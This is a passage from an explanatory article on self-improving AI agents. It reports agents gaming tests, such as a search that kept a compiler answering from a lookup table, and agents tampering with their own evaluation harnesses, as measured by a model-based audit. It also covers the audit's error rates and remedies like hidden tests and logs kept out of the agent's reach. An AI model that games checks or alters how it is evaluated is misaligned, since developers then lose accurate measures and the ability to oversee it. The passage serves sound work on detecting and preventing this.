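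Even a rare exploit can be selected if the loop keeps whichever version scores highest. The search that ended with a compiler that looked up its answers had already produced a genuine compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the lookup table because it passed more of the visible tests. Running the search for longer did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores. More demanding visible tests reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on a database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

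Agents that edit their own harnesses can also alter how they are evaluated. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a model to audit the published records of five systems. Four were self-improving, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. The fifth, ScientistOne, is a research agent that edits its workspace but not its own harness. The model looked for edits that compromised how a system ran its tasks, measured and recorded results, chose between versions or passed information to later rounds.

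| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

These percentages do not measure how often the agents cheated, because an edit could count as a finding even if it was accidental or did not raise the score. For example, losing the record of which version had produced a result could count even if every number was correct.

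The auditing model also makes mistakes. To measure them, the researchers had another model plant harmful edits in real harness changes, along with harmless edits that looked similar. The auditor, GPT 5.6 Luna, found 74.9% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. A round can contain many edits, which makes false alarms add up. With ten harmless edits, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 48% if the errors were independent:

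1 − 0.937^10 ≈ 48%

The true figure is probably lower, because the planted edits resembled harmful ones more closely than most ordinary edits do. Stronger auditors found more of the harmful edits but also raised more false alarms. Claude Opus 5, for example, found 84.2% and wrongly flagged 9.4%. An audit like this is therefore more useful for choosing which edits a person should read than for deciding which to reject automatically.

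Its most useful finding for debugging is that flagged edits can persist long after they are made. The best agent at the end of a run had inherited an average of 5.2 flagged edits in Hyperagents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some dated from the first ten rounds of runs that lasted 80 to 100 rounds, so a developer who examined only the latest edits would have missed them.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

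| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Change one part at a time | Two experiments, one of which also varied other things |
| Check each edit and undo it if it fails | One experiment, which tested several checks together |
| Rerun old tasks | Real cases where it found a fault |
| Keep a working version to return to | Real cases where a company went back |
| Keep tests and logs outside the agent's reach | Advice, though it blocks direct changes by design |
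| Save and describe every version | Advice |

**Changing one part at a time**

Wu, Ren and colleagues compared three ways of improving an agent's harness, each with the same budget. The original harness succeeded in 127 of 267 attempts. Improving its five parts separately and then combining them raised that to 140. Editing all five parts together lowered it to 118, and rewriting the harness without dividing it into parts lowered it to 124.

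Shah and Kathrotia found a smaller advantage for changing one part at a time in their own test. The harness built this way solved 16 of 40 new tasks, while the one built by rewriting everything solved 17. Its main benefit was lower cost, because it processed about a tenth as much text per task. It also solved more tasks, 15 compared with 12, when the researchers moved both harnesses to another model. But only the one-part-at-a-time method had to pass extra checks, and it had 100 trial runs while the rewrite had 24, so we can't tell from this test how much of the difference came from changing one part at a time.

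*ModularRSI* checked each edit to the agent's harness in three ways. The harness had to load correctly, a model had to review the diff for tricks that suited only the practice tasks, and the agent had to run two tasks without breaking down. The system undid any edit that failed a check. Without these checks, successes fell from 140 to 129. *ModularRSI* did not test the undo step separately.

Rerunning old tasks can show whether a change made the agent worse. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, one edit let the agent take 18 turns instead of 12. The edit raised the score on the practice tasks but lowered it on a separate set, so the system rejected it. Ordinary software tests would probably not have caught this. Every change that Ben Sghaier and colleagues linked to a drop in quality had passed the project's automated checks, which tested the harness code and not how well the agent worked. One Qwen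 Code release fixed no more bugs than the previous day's release but used 52% more text per task. The old tasks therefore need to be complete jobs, and the developer should record how much text the agent uses as well as its results.

**Saving every version.** Osmani (2026), in *Self-Improving Coding Agents*, advises saving a commit after every round, keeping a log of what the agent tried, and stopping the loop if a diff is unusually large or touches unrelated files. This is a practitioner's advice, not an experimental result. A useful entry for the retry edit might look like this:

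```text
Version 14, based on version 13
Change: try each failing command three times
Reason: 9 of the last 40 failures were dropped connections
Expected effect: fewer of those failures, same number of turns
Saved with this version: harness code, instructions, memory,
  tools, model name, settings
Result: 64 of 100 old tasks solved (version 13: 60)
```

The developer can check the edit's expected effect as well as the total score. If connection failures stayed the same while the score rose, the edit probably didn't cause the rise.

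Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing tests and logs where the agent can't change them, and preventing an edited harness from giving itself more access than the previous version had. An agent that can run any command with its user's permissions can usually edit files outside the project's folder too, so moving them there, as bmo's developer did with its success rates, is not enough. Developers also need some tests that the agent can't see.

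**Returning to a working version.** Anthropic dealt with two of its three faults by restoring the earlier setting or instruction. Zhou and colleagues note that deeper changes, such as those to control code or model weights, are harder to reverse and to connect with a particular result. An old version may also no longer behave as its record says, because the provider may have changed the model since then. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a version may break newer safety rules without its old score showing it. A developer who returns to version 13 should therefore run the old tasks again before giving it real work.
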